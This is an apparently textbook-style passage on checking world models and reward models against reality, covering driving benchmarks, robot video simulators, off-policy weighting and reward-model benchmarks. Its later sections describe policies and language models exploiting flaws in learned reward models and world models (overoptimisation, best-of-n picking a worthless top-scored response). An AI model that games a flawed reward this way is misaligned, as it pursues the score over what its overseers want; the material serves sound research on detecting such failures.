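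Recorded data can cover enough situations without including expert behaviour. Lutter and colleagues trained models on data from five stages of a policy's training, from random movement to the finished policy. On most tasks, data from the second or third stage was enough for a high reward. Data from random movement was not enough for cartpole. The pole never came near balance in that data, so the planner could swing it up but not keep it there. But in Lambert and colleagues' experiments, planning got worse when all the training points lay very close to the best trajectory, because the model was little help once the cart strayed from it.

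### Low error and failed plans

Lambert and colleagues called the underlying problem objective mismatch, because the model is trained to fit the data but the planner uses it to pursue reward. Besides the cartpole results described earlier, they compared 2,400 models of a simulated running robot and found no clear trend between reward and how well the models fit data covering the whole range of states. They also planned with cartpole models saved at successive points in training. With the probabilistic models, reward peaked and then fell while the held-out error was still slowly falling, so choosing the model with the lowest error would have meant choosing a worse one for planning.

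An average error gives equal weight to mistakes that matter and mistakes that don't. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) added controlled amounts of noise to the parts of the state that a task depended on and to the parts it didn't. Models whose total errors agreed to within 1% differed by 60 percentage points in planning success. The paper also recommends reporting a separate error for each part of the state, but doing so didn't reveal one failure. A model trained on random behaviour had small errors on every part, yet it never predicted that the agent would be carrying the key after picking it up. Pickups are a tiny share of random behaviour, so missing all of them barely raises the average error. The agent never reached the goal with this model, but it succeeded 97% of the time with a model that had larger errors, all in parts of the state irrelevant to the task.

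In *DDP-WM* (2026), a full world model succeeded at pushing a T-shaped block into place 98% of the time, and a simplified version 62%. The paper describes their errors over five predicted steps as nearly identical, but the simplified version had 427 wrong pixels and the full model 361, so the difference in accuracy may explain some of the gap in success. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, between models with similar five-step error whose predicted response had been scaled by different factors. The model with a factor of 1 planned better than the one with a factor of 1.25 on two tasks, equally well on a third and slightly worse on a fourth.

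Lutter and colleagues trained models on 500 recorded runs of a task in which a cup has to catch a ball that hangs from it on a string. When given recorded actions, the models reproduced the collisions between ball and cup. But during planning, the planner often found actions for which the model predicted that the ball would pass through the bottom of the cup, and it tried to carry them out. The planner scored only 200 action sequences each time it replanned, so finding these errors did not take an especially strong search. For a humanoid robot, the planner found actions that the model predicted would make the body float in mid-air.

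Neither kind of prediction error was a reliable guide to which models would plan well. Training on longer sequences of the model's own predictions kept lowering the multi-step error, but planning was best with sequences of three to five steps, and very long sequences reduced the reward on two tasks. The ball task worked only with a coarse time step of 1/20 to 1/25 of a second, even though the error was about ten times higher than at 1/50. Lutter and colleagues explain that the ball's path after a collision needs little precision, as long as the ball cannot go through the cup. An engineer can check whether the model lets the ball through, without new trials, by starting it just above the cup's floor at many speeds and angles and counting how often it comes out underneath.

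### Replayed traffic and traffic that reacts

Self-driving research has tested how well scores on recorded data carry over to simulation, because many planners have been scored on both. In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded scene and proposes a path, and the scene then continues as recorded. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the path and gives the planner the view from the car's new position. An open-loop test in effect uses the log as a world model that predicts everyone else will do the same thing whatever the car does.

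The traditional open-loop score is the distance between the planner's proposed path and the human driver's. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this distance with closed-loop driving scores for seven published planners and reports a rank correlation of −0.36, although the seven pairs in its table give about −0.14. The correlation would be −1 if a smaller distance always meant a higher driving score. With so few planners, neither value differs reliably from zero. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-worst driving score.

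NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, simulates the proposed path for four seconds among recorded traffic and scores the result:

score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12.

NC stands for causing no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the NAVSIM score and closed-loop driving scores. The NAVSIM score ordered 25 of the 28 possible pairs correctly, but all three errors were among its top five planners, the ones someone choosing a planner would consider. SafeDrive, for instance, came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the closed-loop protocol used for these eight results counts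 slow driving separately.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) tested a much larger sample of 83 planners, although most were variants of a few designs. Distance from the human driver's path was almost unrelated to closed-loop scores, while scores from simulating a single plan explained about 70% of their variance (R² = 0.7). To improve on this, Cao and colleagues rendered camera views in advance from positions around the one the human driver reached after four seconds. The planner plans again from these views, and the scores from views nearest the end of its first plan get the most weight. This method raised R² to 0.8 and became the second version of NAVSIM.

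The newest results are much less reassuring. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested whether leading models can make an ordinary turn at a junction. On NAVSIM's recorded turns, four models succeeded in 86–95% of cases under a strict rule. The next table shows the percentage of turns that the same models passed, under a more relaxed rule, in three closed-loop simulators built from real driving recordings:

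| Model | NAVSIM score (version 2) | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100 | 89 | 88 |

The model with the lowest NAVSIM score passed the most turns in two of the three simulators.

Traffic played little part in the failures at junctions. Across the six released models in the study, only about a tenth of the failed turns ended in an at-fault collision with another vehicle, while 38–48%, depending on the simulator, ended with the car leaving the road. In the rest, the car stalled, did not take the turn or never reached the junction. Small errors that built up as the car drove itself contributed to some of the failures. When Gao and colleagues placed the garage model at the human driver's recorded positions inside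 junctions, its plans went outside a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2–3% of frames, compared with 12% when it drove on from its own positions. Turning the car 4 degrees towards a model's weak side at the entrance to a junction made models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Correcting the plans for the car's heading error fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, while corrections of the same size in random directions fixed three. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper on the benchmark's first version, reports results consistent with these. The benchmark's score agreed better with closed-loop runs of 4 seconds than with runs of 15, and letting the other cars react made little difference.

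A closed-loop result still depends on the simulator. WA-JEPA passed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another. Five models in the study, including Gao and colleagues' own, had been trained by their developers on one of the simulators or had published results on it. These models passed 64% of turns in that simulator and 36% in the other two. Splitting data by site can reveal the same kind of gap. In *RECAST* (2026), the same planner got different closed-loop results depending on how the simulator drew the other vehicles. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends at least one test on real logs and one in which traffic reacts.

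The reactions of other drivers matter more when the traffic simulator is itself the world model under test. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, built 2,636 scenes in which the car departs from its recorded path in a way that calls for a response. If the other vehicles simply repeat the log, at least one collides with the car in 83% of the scenes. The next table compares learned traffic models. The collision columns give the average number of vehicles per scene that hit the car through their own fault, first when the model also controls the car and then when the car departs from the log:

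| Traffic model | Average distance from log (m) | Collisions, model controls the car | Collisions, car departs from log |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATK | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| SMART | 0.80 | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 | 0.010 | 0.141 |
| VBD | 1.16 | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| CTG | 1.94 | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| MTR | 2.55 | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| Log replay | 0 | – | 0.983 |

All the learned models do far better than replay. But the three that fit the log best collide 11 to 15 times as often once the car departs from the log, and MTR, which fits it worst, then does about as well as they do. Part of the increase is due to the demanding paths that Zhang and colleagues chose for the car, so the table doesn't give collision rates for ordinary driving. But it shows that closeness to the log is a poor way to choose a traffic model for testing a planner that will leave the log.

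### Weighting the recorded runs

Importance weighting is a method of off-policy evaluation, the estimation of one policy's value from recorded runs of another. It needs no world model, so engineers can use it as an independent check on a policy's predicted value.

Suppose a robot recorded pushes to the left and to the right equally often, and a new policy would push right 90% of the time. Each recorded push to the right then counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times, and each push to the left 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. The weighted average reward estimates what the new policy would earn. For a run of several steps, the weights multiply. If μ(a|s) is the probability that the recorded policy takes action a in state s, and π(a|s) is the same probability for the new policy, run i has the weight

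wᵢ = [π(a₀|s₀)/μ(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁)] × … ,

and the estimate is the average of wᵢ times the run's total reward. On average it is exactly right, provided that the probabilities are correct and the recorded policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might take.

The multiplication also limits the method. If the recorded policy takes each planned action half the time, a run matches a 20-step plan with probability 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A matching run gets a weight of 1,048,576, and every other run gets a weight of zero. With a million logged runs, there is a 39% chance that none matches, and the estimate is then zero however good the plan is. If exactly one matches, the estimate is 1.05 times the reward that run earned.

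The method works much better for a policy that stays close to the recorded one. If the new policy takes one of two actions 60% of the time instead of 50%, 100 recorded runs of 20 steps are still about as informative as 46 runs of the new policy. For a planner that picks a single sequence of actions, the estimate is more useful over short stretches, since a five-step plan matches one recorded run in 32.

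Several refinements reduce the noise. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs keeps the estimate within the range of recorded rewards but adds some bias. Weighting each reward only by the actions that came before it lets many more runs contribute to the estimates of early rewards. A doubly robust estimate starts from the world model's predicted values and corrects them with the weighted log, so it is right on average if either the model or the recorded probabilities are correct.

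Many logs, such as those of human drivers, contain no action probabilities, so engineers have to estimate these as well. No refinement can supply outcomes for actions that the recorded policy never took. In the cup example, no recorded push was faster than 10 centimetres per second, so every run has zero weight in the estimate for the plan to push at 15. Logging more pushes under the same policy would not change that, so someone has to try the faster push to find out what happens.

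## Checking a world model against real outcomes

One real push at 15 centimetres per second would expose the cup model's error, but it would test only one plan. To learn how far a world model can be trusted across many plans, robotics researchers now run the same policies in the model and on the robot, and compare success rates.

The imagined half of the test starts from a real camera image. The policy proposes a short sequence of movements, the world model generates the video that should follow, and the policy chooses its next movements from the last frame. This repeats until time runs out. A person or a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images and video) then judges whether the robot completed the task. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a less demanding version, in which the world model replays the movements recorded in real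 trials. An early error in the generated video can still make the prediction wrong, but it can't lead the policy to make movements it never made on the robot.

### Measures of agreement

Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i, Pᵢ its success rate in the model, and R̄ and P̄ the averages over all policies. The most common measure is the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Pᵢ − P̄) / √( Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ (Pᵢ − P̄)² ).

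The Pearson correlation equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or intercept. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it equals 1 when the model puts all the policies in the right order. The mean absolute gap is the average of |Pᵢ − Rᵢ|.

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) weights ordering mistakes by their cost. For each policy, it takes the pairs that the model orders wrongly, finds the largest real difference among them, and averages the result over all n policies:

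MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [1 if the model orders i and j wrongly, otherwise 0].

Lower is better, and zero means that the model made no ordering mistakes. The next table applies the four measures to two invented models:

| | Real success (%) | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Policy 2 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Policy 3 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Policy 4 | 60 | 80 | 66 |
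| Policy 5 | 65 | 85 | 61 |
| Pearson | | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Spearman | | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.02 |
| Mean absolute gap | | 20 points | 2 points |

Model A scores perfectly on three measures, although it overestimates every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points. An engineer who relied on it and required 80% success would approve policies 4 and 5, which actually succeed 60% and 65% of the time. Model B's estimates are close for every policy, but it ranks the second-best policy first, so choosing its top-ranked policy gives a success rate 5 points below the best available.

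Correlations are also bad at detecting a single badly overrated policy, which is what a planner tends to find. Suppose 50 policies have real success rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and so on up to 99%, and the model predicts each of them exactly. A 51st policy always fails, but the model predicts that it always succeeds. With this policy included, the Pearson correlation is still 0.89, the Spearman correlation 0.88 and the mean absolute gap only 2 points, yet a planner would pick the policy that always fails. MMRV rises from 0 to 0.51 because the model ranks the worst policy above all the others, but it can only reveal the problem if the test includes that policy.

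### Robot policies in generated video

Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGym*, built one of the first video models for this purpose. In an early version of the work, from 2025, they tested it against LIBERO, a physics simulator that stood in for the real world. The policy was OpenVLA, a published network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, and some of the world model's training data came from that same policy. They also made the policy's actions out-of-distribution by adding random noise to them:

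| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, "Spatial" tasks | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA, "Object" tasks | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA, "Goal" tasks | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, "Long" tasks | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Noise level 0.1, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Noise level 0.2, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Noise level 0.5, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The model underrated the familiar policy on every group of tasks and overrated all three noisy ones. Quevedo and colleagues note that it still ranked the noisy policies correctly among themselves, but the ranking fails once the original policy, OpenVLA, is included. Averaged over the four groups, OpenVLA succeeded 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the model, while the least noisy of the other three succeeded 9% of the time in LIBERO and 50% in the model. The two predictions lie within each other's margins of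 error, so the model may not reliably rate the noisy policy higher, but its predictions did not reflect a real difference of 58 percentage points.

The published version moved to real robots. An online summary of it, Paper Notes' *WorldGym*, gives results for three policies on 17 tasks with ten trials each. The policies succeeded in 18.5%, 20.0% and 70.6% of real trials and in 15.5%, 23.8% and 67.4% of imagined ones, a mean absolute gap of 3.3 points. This gap is small, but errors can cancel when averaged over 17 tasks, and the correlation across individual tasks was 0.78. The world model also ranked the three policies correctly, but this is weaker evidence because 170 real trials per policy are too few to separate the two weaker ones.

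Several newer models report higher correlations. *ProWorld* (2026) combines several camera views with predictions of the robot's own joint positions. The WEAVER model of Jain and colleagues does this too, and they trained it further on 50 real trials of each task they would test. Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeSim*, trained a model on 30,110 hours of demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, and report a correlation of 0.99 with success rates in LIBERO. The next table covers the comparisons with real robots, and its intervals follow from the number of points in each:

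| Study | Points compared | Pearson correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quevedo and colleagues | 3 policies on 17 tasks | 0.78 | 0.64–0.87 |
| Jain and colleagues | 2 policies on 5 tasks | 0.87 | 0.53–0.97 |
| *ProWorld* | 12 policy–task pairs | 0.95 | 0.83–0.99 |

The intervals treat the points as independent, but points that share a policy or a task aren't, so the true uncertainty is larger. The correlations are also hard to compare across studies, because a set of very different policies gives a higher correlation than a set of similar ones. A comparison within one test is better evidence of an improvement, and in *ProWorld*'s own test it reached 0.95 while two other world models reached 0.33 and 0.67. Runway's *Accelerating robot policy evaluation*, a company study, reports a correlation of 0.986 on a subset of its policies, but says that it tests only the ranking, not the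 absolute success rates.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest set of real trials among these studies. The team adapted the company's Veo 2 video generator to predict what four cameras would see as a two-armed robot moved. They compared eight versions of a robot policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged the eight-second episodes. Predicted success rates correlated strongly with real ones and ranked the policies accurately, but they were lower than the real ones.

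The team then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and built matching scenes in reality. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that the soft toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. That correlation is weak evidence by itself because there were so few conditions. Even five points would leave a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.99. All the policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, so the model had little difference between them to predict. The videos suggested that many of these failures happened because the robot reached for a familiar object instead. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana.

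### Optimism and pessimism

A world model can both underestimate good policies and overestimate bad ones. *ProWorld* reports the straight line that best fits its 12 points: predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5, in percentage points. The line gives a prediction of about 10% for a policy that never succeeds, the correct rate for one that succeeds 58% of the time, and about 92% for one that always succeeds. Before the model's training data included failures, the line was 0.76 × real success + 18.4. Adding failures therefore removed nearly half of the overestimate for the worst policies, while the correlation barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.95. Random error in the measured real success rates also flattens a fitted line, so it may partly explain why the slope is below 1.

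Video world models may underestimate how often a policy succeeds because contact is difficult to generate. A video of a successful grasp must show the gripper, the object and the effects of the force between them correctly over many frames, so an error is more likely to turn a success into a failure than the reverse. The pretrained models that Jain and colleagues tested underestimated the policies. They had particular trouble with pouring coffee beans, probably because their training data contained few examples of loose grains. Training on the test tasks reduced the problem. The Veo simulator's success rates were also too low, and Choromanski and colleagues name contact, particularly with small objects, as one of its weaknesses.

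Optimism in a world model is more dangerous for a planner because the planner's search favours actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. If nearly all the recorded grasps succeeded, a model may learn that an object moves with the gripper whenever the gripper closes near it. The noisy policies in WorldGym show this effect. Quevedo and colleagues suggest that the model tends to predict false successes when actions are unfamiliar.

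The automatic judge can also inflate a policy's score. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeats the WorldGym comparison in five world models and tests its judge on 48 videos of real robots, half of them successes. The judge made six mistakes, all of them failures that it marked as successes. At that rate it would accept a quarter of all failures, so a policy that really succeeds 20% of the time would appear to succeed 40% of the time even in a perfect world model. For a policy that succeeds 80% of the time, the score would rise only to 85%. Because the test included only 24 failures, the true rate of false passes could be anywhere from 12% to 45%. The early version of Quevedo and colleagues' paper reported very few false passes with a different judge and different videos, so engineers need to test the judge on their own task. They can do this with little extra work by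 using videos of real trials that people have already labelled.

A predicted success rate can also be right for the wrong reasons. If a robot drops half the clothes it picks up, and the model predicts that the robot will fail to pick up half of them, the success rates agree, but an engineer relying on the model would fix the wrong thing. *WorldFailBench* (2026) therefore compares predicted and real failures by type and by the stage at which they happen. On two real tasks for a humanoid robot, sweeping up rubbish and collecting clothes, which of six world models was most accurate depended on the task and on which of these errors one measured.

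*GigaWorld-1* scores individual rollouts from 0 to 3. A correct outcome earns 3 if the video is realistic and 2 if it is flawed, and a wrong outcome earns 1 or 0 on the same basis. Three people scored each complete episode, drawing on 324,000 short segments from more than 100 teams in a public challenge. The paper concludes that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long rollout matters more to policy evaluation than realistic single frames. One weakness of the scale for validation is that a model that always predicts the right outcome in flawed video averages 2, the same as one that produces perfect video but gets half the outcomes wrong. The score also doesn't separate false successes from false failures, which an engineer should count separately.

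### Searching for failures

Testing whether a policy will hurt someone may be too dangerous on hardware. Choromanski and colleagues used their simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. A language model proposed scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, an image generator drew them, and the policy acted in the predicted video. The robot touched a human hand with its gripper when told to quickly grab a red block beside the hand, and it closed a laptop with scissors still inside when told to close it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props and saw the same behaviour on the real robot.

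This is good evidence that the model can find real hazards, even though the success rates it predicted were too low. It doesn't show how often the model misses hazards, which would require real tests of scenes where the model predicted safe behaviour. The same model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere during contact, so a predicted accident also needs checking before anyone redesigns the policy.

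Rare failures are easy to miss even when the model can predict them. If a bag of beans spills in 5% of a model's imagined futures, ten samples will contain no spill 60% of the time. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for the spill instead of relying on random samples. Its video models turn a long list of random numbers into a video, and the same list always gives the same video. The search adjusts the list step by step to make a vision-language model more confident that beans have spilled. Without a limit, it would exploit the video model and produce nonsensical videos. A second term in the objective therefore keeps the list statistically similar to random noise by controlling its overall length, local correlations and frequency spectrum.

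Seo and colleagues report that this search raised the share of real failures and other serious outcomes that their test detected from 54% to 94%. Choosing actions that avoided the predicted failures raised a policy's success rate from 39% to 71%. The detection result doesn't count false alarms, so a user also needs to know how many the search raises. The search covers only outcomes that the model can predict, so it would never find the tipped cup in the cup example.

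### Policies optimised in the model

Most agreement studies test policies that nobody optimised against the model. The eight policy versions in the Veo study learned from demonstrations by human operators, and the three policies in the WorldGym comparison also learned from real robot data. A study can run many real trials on only a few familiar policies, as the Veo study did with more than 1,600 trials. *WorldEval* (2025) also tests published policies, including OpenVLA. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model that ranks such policies well may misrank one that visits new states or exploits an error in the model.

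Some studies have tested optimised policies on real robots. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains a policy by reinforcement learning inside a WorldGym model, with a vision-language model judging success, and reports substantially better performance on real manipulation tasks. Jain and colleagues used WEAVER to simulate several continuations from the same starting point, kept the best one if its predicted value was high enough, and trained the policy on the continuations they kept. This raised success on real robots by 38% without new trials, almost as much as training on selected real data did. They also used WEAVER for planning, choosing the best of four simulated action sequences, which raised success by 14%.

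Choosing the best of four is a weak search, moving the distribution by at most 0.64 nats. A higher real success rate also shows only that the optimised policy is better than the one before it. To measure exploitation, an engineer needs the optimised policy's success rate in the model as well, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's table for Doom. The most informative test set for a planner would include policies saved at several points during optimisation. If the gap between predicted and real success grows from one to the next, the planner has started to exploit the model. ("World models under longer planning" covers experiments that increase the search in this way.)

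An example outside robotics comes from nuclear fusion, where a tokamak holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields and a disturbance called a tearing instability can end the experiment. Jaemin Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Fusion Plasma Tearing Instability with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on past experiments at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to estimate how likely tearing was in the near future. They trained a controller against this network and then let it adjust the heating and shape of the plasma in the real machine. The controller kept the estimated risk of tearing below a set limit under conditions that favour the instability, while the plasma continued to perform well. This shows that a controller optimised against a model trained on past experiments can work on the real machine. However, a few experiments can't show how often the controller would fail,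 and the risk it kept low was the model's own estimate.

### How many real trials

If a policy succeeds in 12 of 20 real trials, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 39% to 78%. With 48 successes in 80 trials, it runs from 49% to 70%. An engineer needs about 350 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% success rate and a 70% one. *GigaWorld-1* cites 100 hours of human work for the 2,500 trials in OpenVLA's evaluation, and at that pace these roughly 700 trials would take 28 hours.

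Small samples also bring back the optimizer's curse. If eight policies all truly succeed 60% of the time and each gets 20 real trials, the highest of the eight scores will average about 75%. The winner's reported success rate should therefore come from new trials.

Imagined trials are cheap but biased, and real trials are unbiased but few. A method called prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines them. The engineer runs many imagined trials, and a small number of real trials whose starting scenes are also run in the model. The paired trials measure the model's bias, which the engineer then removes from the large imagined sample:

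corrected estimate = imagined success over many starts + (real success − imagined success over the paired starts).

Suppose a policy has a success rate of 0.70 in 1,000 imagined trials. From 50 other starts, each run both in the model and in reality, its success rate is 0.68 in the model and 0.54 in reality. The corrected estimate is 0.70 + (0.54 − 0.68) = 0.56. This estimate is right on average even if the model is poor, as long as all the starts are drawn at random from the same set of situations. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela et al., 2025) applies the method to robots, using a physics simulator for the imagined trials.

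How much precision this adds depends on how often the model predicts individual trials correctly. Suppose that among the 50 pairs, the model predicted success in 9 trials that failed and failure in 2 that succeeded. The corrected estimate is then 0.56 ± 0.13, barely more precise than the 0.54 ± 0.14 from the real trials alone. With more disagreements, the corrected estimate could be less precise than the one from the real trials alone.

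A refinement gives the imagined trials a weight w that reflects how well they predict the real ones:

weighted estimate = real success + w × (imagined success over many starts − imagined success over the paired starts).

Setting w = 1 gives the earlier formula, and setting w = 0 ignores the model. In the example, the best weight is 0.58, which gives 0.55 ± 0.11, about as precise as 72 real trials. The correlation between imagined and real outcomes across these pairs is 0.57. At that correlation, even unlimited imagined trials would add only as much precision as 24 extra real ones. With a correlation of 0.9, the same 50 pairs and 1,000 imagined trials would be as precise as about 220 real trials. The correlations reported in robotics papers don't measure this benefit, because they compare success rates across policies or tasks, not the outcomes of single trials.

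The correction also holds only for the policy in the paired trials. In the WorldGym experiment with noise, the model's estimate of the original OpenVLA policy's success rate was about 24 percentage points too low. Adding those 24 points to the estimate for the policy with the least noise would have raised it from 50% to 74%, but that policy's real success rate was 9%. Each new policy a planner produces therefore needs new real trials, however well the model predicted the previous policy's success rate.

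## Checking a reward model before optimising it

Engineers can compare a world model's predictions with what happened next, but for a reward model they usually have only people's choices between two responses. The most common test is therefore agreement with held-out choices, which misses some of the errors that a planner will exploit.

### Fitting scores to choices

The formula in the earlier example of the tidier images, P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Equal scores mean that people choose each response half the time. A lead of 1 means that they choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88%. To fit the reward model, engineers collect pairs in which a person chose one response and rejected the other, and adjust the network to minimise the average of

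loss = −log P(chosen over rejected).

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 higher than the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower, so the pairs that the network gets badly wrong influence the fit most.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt doesn't change the loss, so a response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) includes a term in the squared scores, which is a common way to stop the scores drifting. The method also assumes that one number per response can summarise what people prefer. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the scores imply that they choose A over C 88% of the time, even if they don't.

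### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Guessing gives 50%, and the highest achievable accuracy is usually below 100% because people disagree. If 70% of people prefer A to B, even a perfect reward model will match a randomly chosen person on that pair only 70% of the time.

A reward model can be highly accurate and still lead to very bad results when a policy is optimised against it. Suppose it scores 999 of every 1,000 responses correctly but gives the top score to the remaining one, which is worthless. A random pair includes a worthless response only 0.2% of the time, so the model ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly. But best-of-n sampling with 1,000 samples returns a worthless response 63% of the time. The policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy it could have reached,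 is then large even though the reward model's average error is tiny. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2025) also found that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret.

Wen and colleagues tested how closely accuracy and regret are related by training ten reward models on the same data, with a different share of the choices flipped at random for each. They used each model in turn as the gold reward, which stands in for the true reward. They then optimised a language model against each of the other nine and measured what fraction of the possible gain in gold reward it achieved. Accuracy correlated with this fraction at 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm). More accurate models were therefore better on the whole, but models with similar accuracy could lead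 to quite different policies. The flaws in these models came from random flips, and the correlation might well be weaker for reward models with systematic flaws, such as scoring long answers too highly.

One reason for the gap may be that the test pairs do not resemble what the policy produces. Wen and colleagues tested on responses from the policy itself, but this did not consistently help. The rank correlation with the policy's gain fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. The quality of the responses mattered more. For best-of-n, the most informative pairs contained a middling response and a poor one. For PPO, they contained a good response and a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards responses with a high gold reward, which the reward model then has to tell apart.

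Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 ways of building a test set, using 14 published reward models and a set of 500 maths problems. For each reward model they ran best-of-n sampling with up to 1,024 samples and measured how far the curve of its scores departed from the curve of true accuracy. ("Reward models under stronger optimisation" covers such curves.) They then checked how well each test set predicted this degree of overoptimisation. A reward model passed an item only if it scored every correct solution above every incorrect one. The last column gives the share of the variation between reward models that the test explained, with one of two language models:

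| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One by a human | One by GPT-4 without feedback training | 0.03 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4 without feedback training | 0.18 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o solution in three styles | 0.21 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three by randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
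| Three by randomly chosen models | Three by randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The first row follows the maths part of RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. It predicted almost nothing, which Kim and colleagues put down partly to length. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-rewritten ones 407, so a reward model could tell them apart without checking the maths. Rewording one wrong answer in three styles added little, whereas wrong answers from several models contained different mistakes.

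The values in the table are high partly because the reward models were tested and used on the same maths problems. Also, the test designs that best predicted overoptimisation were not the best at predicting results after PPO. One design with an r² of nearly 0.9 for overoptimisation had only 0.74 for PPO, while another had more than 0.83 for PPO. With only 14 reward models, that difference could be due to chance. A test set of this kind is still a useful first filter, because measuring overoptimisation directly takes over 500,000 generated responses per reward model.

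*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) also reports that existing reward model benchmarks did not accurately predict how well the trained language models would perform. The successor benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (2025), gives a strong signal for best-of-n sampling, though its paper describes accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning.

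### Scores too close together

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be a poor training signal. Reinforcement learning uses the differences between the scores of the responses that the policy samples. If those scores are nearly equal, each update barely changes the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this spread by the variance of the scores, called the reward variance. It proves that the minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is bounded below by a quantity inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes this bound ten times as long.

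Razin and colleagues used one reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on its judgements and made a sixth by compressing the stand-in's scores without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. When they trained a language model against each, the perfectly accurate one raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first epochs, training against some of the five raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26.

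The variance of a reward model's scores correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. The negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy does harm, because the comparison covers few reward models and includes one designed to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. An average of variance and accuracy correlated best, at 0.94. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, since the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could then fall. Variance doesn't matter for best-of-n sampling, which only picks the highest-scoring response.

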